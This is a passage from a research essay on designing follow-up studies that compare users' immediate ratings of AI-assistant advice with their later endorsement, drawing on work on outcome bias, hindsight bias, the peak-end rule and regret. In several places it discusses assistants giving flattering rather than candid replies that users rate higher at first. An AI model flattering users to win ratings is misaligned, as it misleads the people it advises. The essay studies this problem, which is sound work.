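Before she gets the information, Ruth prefers the flattering reply in every case. The information reverses her preference if her only problem is misprediction, and has no effect if her only problem is present bias. If she has both problems, the candid reply gains 1.2 points, but she still prefers the flattering one. Researchers should therefore look at how far ratings move as well as which reply is rated higher.

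A real test would be harder to interpret. The information has to correct the specific mistake Ruth is making. If she is right that the manager will be furious but wrong about how long this will upset her, a forecast of his fury won't help, but reports from people who have had similar talks might. If her rating doesn't change, she may not believe the information. If it does change, a vivid account of Thursday may have made her give it more weight, so information could also affect present bias a little.

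Researchers could also vary when they ask people what advice they want. If Ruth has present bias, she will want candour when asked on Sunday and flattery when asked on Monday, whereas a stable misprediction would affect both answers equally. But Ruth is also angrier on Monday. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists projection bias, the tendency to exaggerate how closely our future tastes will resemble our current ones, as a common error of prediction. An angry Ruth may assume that she will still want sympathy on Thursday, and change her mind for that reason rather than because of present bias. A study of advice would need to match people's moods on the two days, much as Read and van Leeuwen matched hunger in their snack experiment.

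Ruth may be wrong about why she liked a reply, because people can misjudge what drives their preferences. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 professionals pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI assistant help them answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Across 750 choices, effort was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.6, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first.

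Urgency and effort had nearly equal average ranks, 2.06 and 2.18, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. The loss in predictive accuracy was also small. A rule that weighted the factors by what people said predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on the choices themselves.

Lai and colleagues also report that participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing and in 66% of their reflections at the end, and suggest that people reconstruct their motives in hindsight. But each reflection covered nearly three times as many themes as each reason did, and urgency's share of all themes mentioned rose only from about 20% to about 24%. Participants made and explained their choices in a single sitting and never received a draft, so the study compares stated with revealed preferences and does not measure how ratings change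 over time.

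## How memory and outcomes distort later judgments

When Ruth answers the follow-up survey, she knows how the talk went, which she could only guess on Monday. Her retrospective endorsement is therefore better informed than her thumbs-up, but it also has errors. The same advice can look better or worse to her depending on how things turned out, which parts of the episode she remembers and when the researcher contacts her.

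### Outcome bias

People show outcome bias when they judge a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a series of medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation, and his physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this same decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

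Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the difference. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online and showed each person only one version. The decision scored 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the result, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from praise for success and how much from blame for failure.

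Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said they shouldn't, but their ratings still depended on outcomes. Most of the online participants thought outcomes should count, and even among the 44 who disagreed, the gap was 0.75 points. When asked whether advice was good, many users may therefore judge whether it worked instead.

Suppose a thousand people in Ruth's position ask the assistant what to do. A private talk has a 70% chance of success and waiting has a 50% chance, so the assistant recommends the talk, and they all follow the advice. It was the best advice available to each of them, but if users judge purely by results, the 300 whose talks go badly will condemn it.

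This does less damage if the developer looks only at the total. Had the assistant told everyone to wait, 500 would have condemned the advice, so the better recommendation still gets fewer condemnations. Luck averages out over a thousand users with the same problem, but not for a single user, and comparisons between different problems can be badly misleading. If the best remedy for a stubborn problem works 30% of the time and everything else works 10% of the time, most people who get excellent advice will condemn it, while mediocre advice about an easy problem might please 90%.

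Users are unlikely to judge purely by results. In the bypass experiment, even decisions that ended in death scored slightly above zero on average. If ratings of the assistant's advice followed the same pattern, recommending the talk would earn an average of 0.7 × 1.78 + 0.3 × 0.68 = 1.45, and recommending waiting would earn 1.23. The better advice would earn only 0.22 points more on average, while luck in the outcome would change an individual rating by 1.10 points, five times as much.

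Some of this movement is reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a result can be fair evidence about a decision when the person judging doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Their students knew the odds, but Ruth doesn't know how good the assistant's advice usually is. Suppose half its recommendations are good, with a 70% chance of success, and half are poor, with a 40% chance. After a failure, the probability that Ruth received a good one falls from 50% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or 33%. Her confidence in the advice should fall by that much, and only a larger drop would be a bias.

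Outcomes also affect whether people want the same adviser again. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for them both, and that a red card would win each of them $20. After two wins, 18 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. If users of an assistant behave similarly, those who had bad luck will tend to stop using it, and a later survey of only active users will mostly reach those who had good luck.

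Baron and Hershey also found that people's ratings of a decision depended on how the rejected option would have turned out. People rated someone's decision to take a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave it 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Ruth will never find out how waiting would have gone, but someone who asks whether to sell shares can look up the price a year later.

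### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias makes whatever happened seem to have been likely all along, whereas outcome bias can occur even when everybody agrees on the odds. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes experiments in which students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account, while others also read that one of the outcomes had happened, which was often untrue.

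Students who had not learned of any outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57.2%. The average estimate for a Gurka victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who believed the Gurkas had won. Believing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

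The outcome that students believed also affected which facts they thought mattered. They rated the relevance of a statement that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed that the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11. After a disastrous talk, Ruth may likewise recall how badly the manager took a complaint last spring and blame the assistant for not asking about his temper.

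In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without it, and they overestimated how much they would have known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replication studies, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, which repeated this second experiment with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Researchers have also found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the failures cast more doubt on the size of Fischhoff's original effects than on whether the bias exists.

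If Ruth's hindsight bias were of average size, a talk that had a 30% chance of failing on Monday would seem to her, after it failed, to have had a 41% chance. Waiting had a 50% chance of failing, so she should still think the talk was the better choice. She would change her mind only if the decision had been close, for example if waiting had a 35% chance of failing. Hindsight bias of this size mostly distorts judgments of close decisions, but people may bring those to an assistant most often.

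When advice succeeds, hindsight bias can affect the two parts of retrospective endorsement differently. Ruth would be surer that the advice was good to follow, because its success now seems inevitable. But she might value having received it less, because she would also feel she had known what to do all along. If a survey's only question is whether the advice was helpful, she has to choose which of these judgments to report.

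### Peaks, endings and duration

People also misjudge how bad an experience was as a whole. According to the peak-end rule, they judge it roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and largely ignore how long it lasted. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study in which people read discomfort ratings that a stranger had supposedly made every five minutes. They thought the series 2, 5, 8, 4 was much less unpleasant than the series 2, 5, 8, even though it added five more minutes of discomfort. The longer series has a higher total, 19 rather than 15, but the average of its peak and its end is lower, 6 rather than 8.

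Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether this would lead people to choose more pain for themselves. In one trial, 32 male students held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about a degree but stayed unpleasant. When they had to pick one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one.

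The ending seems to explain this preference. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell clearly in the last 30 seconds, 17 preferred the longer trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly. On average, the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they gave duration little weight when choosing. In a repeat without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

In a 1996 study, Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients having a colonoscopy. The 154 patients rated their pain every minute and judged the whole procedure both immediately afterward and a month later. Pain at the worst and final moments predicted these judgments well. The procedure's duration, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, had no significant effect on them.

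Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, followed this with a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the physician left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients remembered slightly less discomfort overall, 4.4 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.9. The trial also gives a reason not to take the peak-end rule too literally, because patients' memories correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with their worst (0.44) or final pain (0.33). The procedure's length again hardly mattered.

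These memories may have influenced whether patients returned. Of those who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst on a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% came back for another within about five years, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the mildest.

If Ruth's strain is 2, 5 and then 8 in the three weeks after the talk, a survey at the end of the third week reaches her at the worst point. A fourth week at 4 would add to her total strain but might improve her answer. Duration neglect would also favour advice that leads to long, mild trouble. A user who has a tense fortnight with her manager and another who has an equally tense year could give much the same answer.

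The rule describes how people judge their own discomfort over minutes rather than months, so it applies more directly to questions like "Did the advice make you feel better?" than to whether the advice was good.

### Defending a choice

Unlike the students in the outcome experiments, who judged other people's decisions, Ruth acted on the advice herself, which gives her a reason to defend it. Psychologists attribute such self-justification to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, such as "I am sensible" and "I did something foolish". Ruth can relieve the discomfort by deciding that what she did wasn't foolish.

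In Jack Brehm's free-choice experiment, published in 1956, people rated several household items, chose one of two to keep, and rated them all again. They tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, as if to reassure themselves.

Chen and Risen objected in 2010 that the method would produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true ratings are 6 for a toaster and 5 for a lamp, but the ratings she gives vary a little from day to day, and on the first day she gives both 5.5. She then chooses the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her most likely ratings are 6 and 5. Her ratings now differ by one point, even though she preferred the toaster all along. Chen and Risen showed that the gap also appeared when people chose after giving both sets of ratings, so their choice could not have influenced either set.

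Later experiments removed this problem by ensuring that the choice could not reflect an existing preference. In 2010, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan had people choose between holiday destinations without seeing which was which. People still rated a destination higher after they believed they had chosen it, but not when a computer had chosen for them.

The objection also doesn't apply to Gilbert and Ebert's poster experiment, because people learned whether they could exchange their poster only after choosing it. Any hidden preference should therefore have been equally common in both groups, so it can't explain why only one group grew fonder of the poster.

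Chen and Risen's objection also applies to studies of advice. Suppose two users both rate a reply 5 out of 7, but one likes it more than her rating shows. She is more likely to follow it, and she will probably rate it higher a month later. A researcher who compares people who followed the advice with people who didn't will then find a gap in later ratings that looks like self-justification, even if none occurred.

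Real self-justification should usually raise the endorsement of advice that users followed, especially if they can't undo what they did. It could also explain some of the cases in which Sharma and colleagues found users still defending a conspiracy theory after it had cost them money, though these users may have seen no reason to doubt it. But someone who follows advice can also protect her self-image by blaming the adviser. If Ruth feels that the assistant made the decision, she can call the advice terrible without calling herself foolish. The holiday experiment offers some support for this, since people did not defend a choice that a computer had made. Aiyer and colleagues also found that failure lowered ratings of the bypass decision by 1.36 points when the physician had made it and by 0.86 when the patient had. Self-justification may therefore raise endorsement of the assistant's advice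 most when users feel that the decision was their own.

### Two days and two years

The size and direction of these errors depend on when the researcher asks. If the researcher asks on Wednesday, two days after the chat, Ruth has not yet had the talk and can only repeat her in-the-moment judgment, though more calmly. If the researcher asks on Saturday, two days after the talk, she knows that the manager took it badly but not that he will move her off the project. Outcome bias and hindsight bias can therefore arise only from his reaction at that point. Self-justification may already have begun, since the posters rose in people's rankings within fifteen minutes.

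Two years later, Ruth knows much more about the consequences, but they are harder to trace to the advice. If her new team has led to a promotion, she may credit the assistant with it. If the company has closed, she may have trouble judging the conversation separately from everything that followed. Outcome bias can then lead her to judge the advice by a large result, most of which the assistant had little to do with.

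What people regret may also change over time. Gilovich and Medvec argued in the 1990s that people regret their actions more in the short run and their failures to act more in the long run. When asked about the past week, people regretted actions about as often as inaction, but when they looked back over their whole lives, most of their regrets were about inaction. One explanation is that people repair or explain away a bad action, while the imagined benefits of something they never tried can keep growing. Keinan and Kivetz similarly found that regret about indulging fades, while regret about passing up an indulgence can grow.

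The evidence that people regret inaction more in the long run is weaker than it sounds. Gilovich and Medvec mainly compared recent regrets with distant ones, or asked people to imagine how someone else would feel, rather than following the same decisions for years. People may also forget most of their small bad actions, which would leave large missed opportunities to dominate a list of lifetime regrets.

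If the pattern holds for advice, it affects comparisons between bold and cautious recommendations. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth to have the talk and tells her colleague Sam, who has the same problem, to say nothing. Both are unhappy with the result. After two days, Ruth is likely to feel more regret, because she did something and it went wrong. After two years, Sam may feel more, because he still wonders what would have happened if he had spoken up. A developer who relied only on the early survey would tend to train the assistant toward caution, and one who relied only on the late survey would tend to train it toward action, even if both pieces of advice were equally good. The effect on endorsement should be smaller, since people can regret a decision without faulting the advice.

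| Distortion | Effect on endorsement of followed advice | Information that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome bias | Raises it after a good result and lowers it after a bad one | The chance of success at the time, and ratings from people who don't know the result |
| Hindsight bias | Lowers it after a failure; after a success, makes the advice seem right but less necessary | The user's own forecast, recorded before she acted |
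| Peak-end rule | Raises it if trouble has eased by the time of the survey, lowers it if trouble is at its worst, and hides how long trouble lasted | Ratings of how the user felt at intervals after acting |
| Self-justification | Usually raises it, but may lower it if the user blames the assistant | A comparison between groups that differ by chance in whether they could undo the decision |
| Changing pattern of regret | Lowers it early for failed advice to act, and later for advice to hold back | Answers from the same users at both dates, with advice to act and advice to hold back kept separate |

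## How to design a study that questions advice-takers again

A good study begins before anyone acts on the advice, because researchers who first contact Ruth after the talk can't correct for most of these distortions. They would need to know what she thought of the advice on Monday and how likely she thought the talk was to succeed, and by then her memory of both is unreliable.

### What to randomise and whom to compare

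Researchers can find out how well in-the-moment ratings predict retrospective endorsement by asking the same users for both and checking how closely the answers agree. They need to randomise only if they want to know why the answers disagree, or what a developer should do about it.

A developer would most naturally randomise whether each user gets a candid or a flattering version of the assistant. A difference in their later answers then can't arise because people who like flattery chose the flattering version. If users rated the flattering version higher at first but the candid one higher three weeks later, the developer would know that training on the first ratings favours the wrong version. Researchers can also test for misprediction by randomising who gets accurate information before rating the advice. Randomising when users get the follow-up survey shows how much their answers depend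 on timing.

To learn whether advice helps, researchers need a comparison group that didn't get it. People often ask for advice when a problem is at its worst, so many would feel better three weeks later anyway. The simplest comparison group has no chat, but any difference might then come from 20 minutes of friendly attention rather than the advice. Luettgau and colleagues avoided this by having their control group chat about hobbies. However, the chatbot made suggestions about hobbies too, and 59.5% of the control group later said they had followed its advice. Researchers could also compare the assistant with a friend or a search engine, which is closer to what users would otherwise rely on. People who got no advice have none to endorse, so researchers can compare them with the others only on well-being and similar outcomes.

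### The first rating

Users should give the first rating soon after the chat, before they act on the advice. The later survey should use the same wording and scale, because otherwise a change in the answer may come from a change in the question. A thumbs-up is a poor baseline because, unlike a seven-point scale, it doesn't let researchers distinguish a user who now likes the advice slightly less from one who now thinks it was terrible.

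Researchers can easily add a few questions at this stage. Before the chat, they can ask Ruth what she means to do, since she may already have planned the talk. Afterwards, they can ask how likely she thinks the talk is to go well, so that they can check for hindsight bias later. They can also ask whether she expects to be glad of the advice in three weeks. Comparing her eventual answer with that forecast measures misprediction much more directly than comparing it with her satisfaction on Monday.

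Asking for a first rating can change the second one. Ruth may remember her answer and repeat it, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did, or the questions may make her more critical. One participant in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed her. Researchers can measure this effect by having a random group skip the first rating and comparing its later answers with everyone else's.

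### When to return

Luettgau and colleagues invited everyone back after two to three weeks. With a fixed interval, researchers know exactly who failed to reply, and randomly assigned groups stay comparable. But by the follow-up, one user may have acted on the advice the morning after receiving it, while another is still putting it off.

The alternative is to wait for an event, as BITE does when it looks for an email related to the earlier chat. This reaches users when they have something new to judge. But people who ignore the advice may never trigger the event, in which case they are never surveyed. If a candid assistant led more users to act than a flattering one, more of its users would also be surveyed, and researchers would be comparing different kinds of people.

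Triggers can also miss a lot. BITE responds only if the email and the chat share more than half of their combined distinct words, so an email with 100 distinct words could never match a chat with 300. Ruth's talk might not produce any email.

The date of the follow-up survey can affect which advice looks better. *Decision regret of cancer patients after radiotherapy* describes a large study of men with prostate cancer in which the share reporting regret rose over time after radiotherapy but fell among those whose doctors only monitored the cancer. A single survey would have measured the difference between the treatments at one point in time, but not how it was changing.

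A reasonable compromise is to contact everyone on two fixed dates, one soon after most users expect to act and one much later, and to begin each survey by asking whether they have acted yet. Users who haven't can still give their considered opinion of the advice, but researchers should report those answers separately.

### What to show users and what to ask them to report

Three weeks after a chat, users probably remember the event they wanted advice about much better than the assistant's reply. Showing them the transcript lets them judge what the assistant wrote instead of a vague memory of it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues showed users the original prompt and reply, and their interviews suggest that reassessment depended on whether people could reconstruct what they had asked and which parts of the reply they had used. But rereading a warm, fluent reply may also revive the impression it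 first made.

If researchers show users their old rating before asking for a new one, some will repeat it to seem consistent, and others will take the question as a hint that they should change it. Researchers can avoid most of this bias by asking users to rate the advice from memory, then showing them the transcript and asking them to rate it again. They can reveal the old rating at the end, when they ask anyone whose rating changed why it did.

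The easiest way to measure whether people followed advice is to ask them. Luettgau and colleagues did this, and acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought was expected. A yes-or-no question also misses cases where someone followed only part of the advice. One BITE participant, for example, used a chatbot's travel plan to find sights and hotels but rearranged the schedule. Researchers can therefore ask about each recommendation in the transcript separately, such as whether Ruth talked to the manager privately and whether she brought the emails. Receipts, sent messages and browsing records give firmer evidence, but collecting them reduces participants' privacy, and they would provide little evidence of what happened in a private conversation.

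Even if a study proves that Ruth did what the assistant suggested, the assistant may not have influenced her. In BITE's daily check-ins, participants kept reporting that they acted on chatbots' recommendations even on days when they felt less influenced by the chatbots. It therefore helps to know what Ruth already planned to do before the chat.

Researchers should record outcomes separately from endorsement, where possible as facts that someone else could check, such as whether a participant is still on a project. They should also ask about events the participant couldn't have foreseen. They should ask for the endorsement before asking what happened, because recalling a bad result just before judging the advice could increase outcome bias.

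### Wording the question

Small differences in wording can reverse Ruth's answer.

| Question | Can researchers ask it before she acts? | Can they ask someone who ignored the advice? | Ruth's answer after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were you satisfied with the advice? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it help? | Only about the chat itself | Yes, if it helped them think | No, she lost the project |
| Would you follow it again? | No | No | Depends on what she imagines knowing |
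| Are you glad you received it? | Only as a first impression or a forecast | Yes | Yes |

"Were you satisfied?" is the easiest question to repeat word for word, but a user can be satisfied because the reply was polite and quick. "Did it help?" is prone to outcome bias because it is about the result.

The question "Would you follow it again?" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether respondents should consider what they have learned since. If Ruth has since heard about the budget, she could answer no because she would now wait for a better week, or yes because she imagines knowing only what she knew on Monday. Researchers should specify which knowledge to use, for example by asking "Given what you knew at the time, was this good advice to follow?"

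The question "Are you glad you received this advice?" suits every user, including one who rejected the advice but found that it clarified her thinking. Researchers should also ask whether the advice was good to follow, because hindsight bias can make successful advice seem right but unnecessary.

### The Decision Regret Scale

Researchers could also use an existing questionnaire. In *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003) tested five statements that patients rate from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Patients say whether their decision was right, whether it was wise, whether they regret it, whether they would make it again and whether it did them a lot of harm. Each answer scores 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, with higher scores for more regret, and the patient's overall score is the average of the five.

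Brehaut and colleagues gave the scale to four groups of patients who faced different decisions. Answers to the five statements were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.81 to 0.92, where 1 is the maximum). Patients with more regret were less satisfied with their decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60) and reported more conflict over it (correlations of 0.31 to 0.52).

The harm item can make a study of advice count people as regretful because something bad happened to them, even if they stand by their decision. Suppose Ruth agrees, though not strongly, that her decision was right and wise and that she would make it again, and disagrees, though not strongly, that she regrets it. Each of these answers scores 25. She also agrees that the choice did her a lot of harm, which scores 75, so her overall score is 35. Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016), in *More primary care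 patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, classify scores of 30 or more as moderate to strong regret, though they note that researchers have not agreed on a cut-off.

Regret scores also tend to bunch at the bottom. Becerra-Perez and colleagues phoned 258 Canadian patients two weeks after a visit to a family doctor. Their average score was 11.7, and 43% scored zero, which leaves little room to detect an improvement. Among patients who were markedly uncertain about their decision just after the visit, 22% later reported moderate to strong regret, compared with 9% of the others. A study of chatbot advice could ask about uncertainty along with the first rating, as a possible early sign of regret.

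Researchers who want to measure change should know how much scores vary when nothing has happened. Brehaut and colleagues didn't test this for the Decision Regret Scale, according to *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer*. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) later did, in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, and found a test-retest reliability of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical scores. Answers to a scale's items can also be less consistent with each other in a new sample. *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy* reports a Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, of only 0.401 and warns readers to treat its regret results with caution.

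PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, part of a catalogue of research measures, also recommends the scale for a single, distinct decision and describes it as poorly suited to an ongoing process. It would suit Ruth's talk better than months of chatting about her career. *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* (Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues, 2022) found that the scale worked well among 2,534 Italian students, but the students estimated their regret about imagined choices, such as relaxing with a film or cleaning the house.

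Replacing "decision" with "advice" in the Decision Regret Scale would create a different questionnaire that nobody has validated. The Ottawa institute that distributes the scale also forbids changes other than naming the decision (OHRI, *Decision Regret Scale*). Researchers can use the original scale for Ruth's decision and ask about the advice separately.

Other scales make finer distinctions. Marcatto and Ferrante's 2008 scale distinguishes regret from disappointment. According to Wikipedia's *The Regret and Disappointment Scale*, respondents say whether things would have gone better if they had chosen differently or if events had taken another course. Ruth would pick the second answer. *The Regret Elements Scale* (Buchanan, Summerville and colleagues, 2016) separates the painful feeling of regret from the thought that another choice would have been better.

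Questions about regret can also affect the people who answer them, as *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret* (Oman, Durand and colleagues, 2022) reports from research on breast cancer surgery.

### People who don't answer

Suppose 540 of 1,000 users would endorse the advice three weeks later. Of those users, 70% answer the survey, compared with 35% of the rest, perhaps because unhappy users have stopped using the assistant and ignore its emails.

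| | Users | Answer | Don't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would endorse the advice | 540 | 378 | 162 |
| Wouldn't | 460 | 161 | 299 |
| Total | 1,000 | 539 | 461 |

Of the 539 people who answer, 378 endorse the advice, so the survey shows 70% endorsement when the true figure is 54%. Surveying ten times as many users in the same way would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about 16 points too high.

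Researchers can calculate the lowest and highest endorsement rates consistent with the answers they have. If none of the 461 users who didn't answer would endorse the advice, the rate is 378 out of 1,000, or 38%. If all of them would, it is 839 out of 1,000, or 84%. Researchers can't narrow this range without assumptions about the missing users. Its width always equals the share of users who didn't answer, here 46 points.

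A mild assumption narrows the range: if neither endorsers nor non-endorsers answer at more than twice the other group's rate, endorsement is between 54% and 82%. Researchers can get a more precise estimate by choosing 100 of the missing users at random and trying very hard to reach them, by phone or with a larger payment. If all 100 respond, about 35 will endorse the advice. Applying that share to all 461 missing users brings the overall estimate back to about 54%, usually within 4 or 5 points of the true figure.

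The best solution is to lose fewer people. Luettgau and colleagues paid participants at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 for the second, and about 95% returned. They left out people with missing data, which assumes that dropouts resemble everyone else, but so few were missing that the assumption hardly matters for their main figure. Whatever the missing participants would have answered, the share of advised participants who reported following the advice would be between about 72% and 77%. BITE obtained both ratings for only 71 of 182 conversations, so the equivalent range for all 182 would be 61 percentage points wide.

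In an experiment, researchers should also check whether the groups lose users at similar rates. Equal rates are reassuring but don't prove that the groups are still comparable, because one assistant may lose its most satisfied users and the other its least satisfied.

### Regression to the mean

Some ratings change even when nobody changes their mind. A rating partly reflects a lasting opinion and partly temporary factors, such as mood or a careless tap. Many users who give a 5 out of 5 happen to be in a good mood, and they probably won't all be in one next time.

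Suppose the average rating is 3.5 both after the chat and three weeks later, the ratings are equally spread out both times, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The expected later rating is then

3.5 + 0.5 × (first rating − 3.5).

Users who first gave a 5 will average 4.25 later, and those who first gave a 2 will average 2.75. The temporary part of the ratings can produce both changes by itself, so a researcher who surveyed only the users who gave a 5 would be wrong to conclude that they had come to regret the advice. A researcher who surveyed only those who gave a 2 might make the opposite mistake and conclude that they had come to appreciate it.

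Following up all users, whatever their first rating, avoids selecting people who rated the advice highly partly because of a passing mood. If researchers can follow up only enthusiasts, they can ask them to rate the advice again the next morning, before acting on it, and use that second rating as the baseline. By then, most of the drop caused by passing moods will already have happened.

A second rating before users act also helps researchers interpret the correlation between the first ratings and those given three weeks later, after users have acted. If that correlation is 0.5, and ratings on Monday evening and Tuesday morning also correlate at only 0.5, passing influences can account for all of the later disagreement. If the Monday and Tuesday ratings correlate at 0.8 instead, the drop to 0.5 suggests that many users changed their minds.

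### Followers and non-followers

Comparing users who followed advice with users who didn't can give a misleading measure of the advice's value, because users choose whether to follow it, and their reasons may also affect how things turn out.

Imagine 1,000 people whom the assistant advises to talk to their managers. Half have reasonable managers. Of these people, 80% have the talk, and 80% are content a month later whether they had it or not. Of the other half, who have difficult managers, 40% have the talk, and 40% are content either way. The talk therefore has no effect on whether people are content. Yet 67% of the people who followed the advice are content (400 of 600), compared with 50% of those who didn't (200 of 400).

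Something similar may have happened in the UK trial. Participants who later reported following the advice improved more in well-being than the others, but part of this difference was already present right after the chat, before they could have acted on the advice.

Researchers can't easily force people to follow advice, but they can randomly encourage it. Suppose they send a reminder to 1,000 users and send none to another 1,000. With the reminder, 75% follow the advice and 62% are content a month later. Without it, 60% follow the advice and 59% are content. If the reminder affects contentment only by getting people to follow the advice, the 3-point gain comes entirely from the 15% of users it persuaded. For them, following the advice raised the chance of being content by 3/15, or 20 percentage points. The result may not apply to people who would have followed the advice anyway or would never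 follow it.

This method fails if the encouragement also changes the advice. Luettgau and colleagues found that giving the chatbot personal information raised the reported rate of following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Because that information may also have improved the advice, they could not have used it to isolate the effect of following the advice.

### Reversals behind a stable average

An average can stay the same while many users change their minds in opposite directions. If 540 of 1,000 users tap the thumbs-up after the chat and 540 endorse the advice three weeks later, the two groups may not be the same people.

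| | Endorse it later | Don't endorse it later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 340 | 200 | 540 |
| No thumbs-up | 200 | 260 | 460 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Approval was 54% both times, but the matching totals hide the 400 users who reversed their judgment. The thumbs-up was only a modest guide to what a particular user would think later. Users who tapped it had a 63% chance of endorsing the advice later, compared with 43% for the rest.

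If every user's rating fell by exactly one point when they were asked again, the average would drop sharply, but the first ratings would still perfectly predict which advice users later preferred. A uniform fall would do little harm in RLHF, because the reward model learns from differences between answers.

In the BITE study, participants raised 18 of their relevance ratings and lowered 36, while the average fell by only 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Some of these changes may have been noise. To estimate how many, researchers would need a group who rated the same reply twice without acting on it in between.

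Researchers should publish the full table of first and later answers separately for each kind of advice. If 200 users turned against the advice they received and another 200 came to endorse it, the average could stay the same. But if most of the first group had received flattery and most of the second had received criticism, the tables would show developers which immediate ratings to distrust.

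## Experiments that reveal the outcome and ask for a second rating

Researchers can avoid many problems of a long follow-up by choosing a decision whose outcome they already know. If Ruth were buying a television instead of confronting her manager, a researcher could ask her to rate a shopping chatbot, tell her what the television was really like, and ask for a second rating a minute later. She would have little time to forget the chat or drop out of the study.

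Liang and colleagues ran an experiment like this to test their method of training chatbots. Two other experiments cover parts of the same question. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked people how they would feel after a decision went badly. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured how conversations with a chatbot changed people's choices.

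| Experiment | Rating before the outcome | Judgment after the outcome | Regret | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping with a chatbot | Yes | Yes, a second rating | Whether buyers returned the item | Yes, in a pretend shop |
| Imagined bad outcomes | No | Willingness to take the adviser's advice again | Yes, but imagined | No, the story fixed them |
| Thirty decision tasks | Yes | No | No | Yes, most with real money |

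### Foresight value and hindsight value

In Liang and colleagues' main setting, a customer chooses among three products in an online shop. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The customer can't see the features and has to ask. She has one firm requirement, for example 8K resolution, and her decision gets a score that the researchers call true utility:

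- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price she paid.

If the cheapest 8K television costs $800 and she pays $1,000 for another 8K model, she scores 800/1,000 = 0.8. The measure is crude, because an unsuitable product scores −1 whether it cost $20 or $2,000, and paying ten times the lowest price for a suitable one still scores higher than buying nothing. But the score depends only on facts, so researchers can check the customer's ratings against it.

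When the chat ends, the customer doesn't know her score. The foresight value is the score she expects, given what she now believes about the products. The hindsight value is the score that a separate source of information predicts for her. In symbols,

foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) *U*(*s*),

hindsight value = Σ *P*(*s*) *U*(*s*).

Each *s* is a possible state of the world, such as "this television has 8K resolution", and Σ sums over all of them. *U*(*s*) is how well things would go for the customer if *s* were true, given how she will act. *b*(*s*) is the probability she assigns to *s* after the chat. *P*(*s*) is the probability assigned by a world model, which predicts outcomes and, in this method, does so without seeing the chat.

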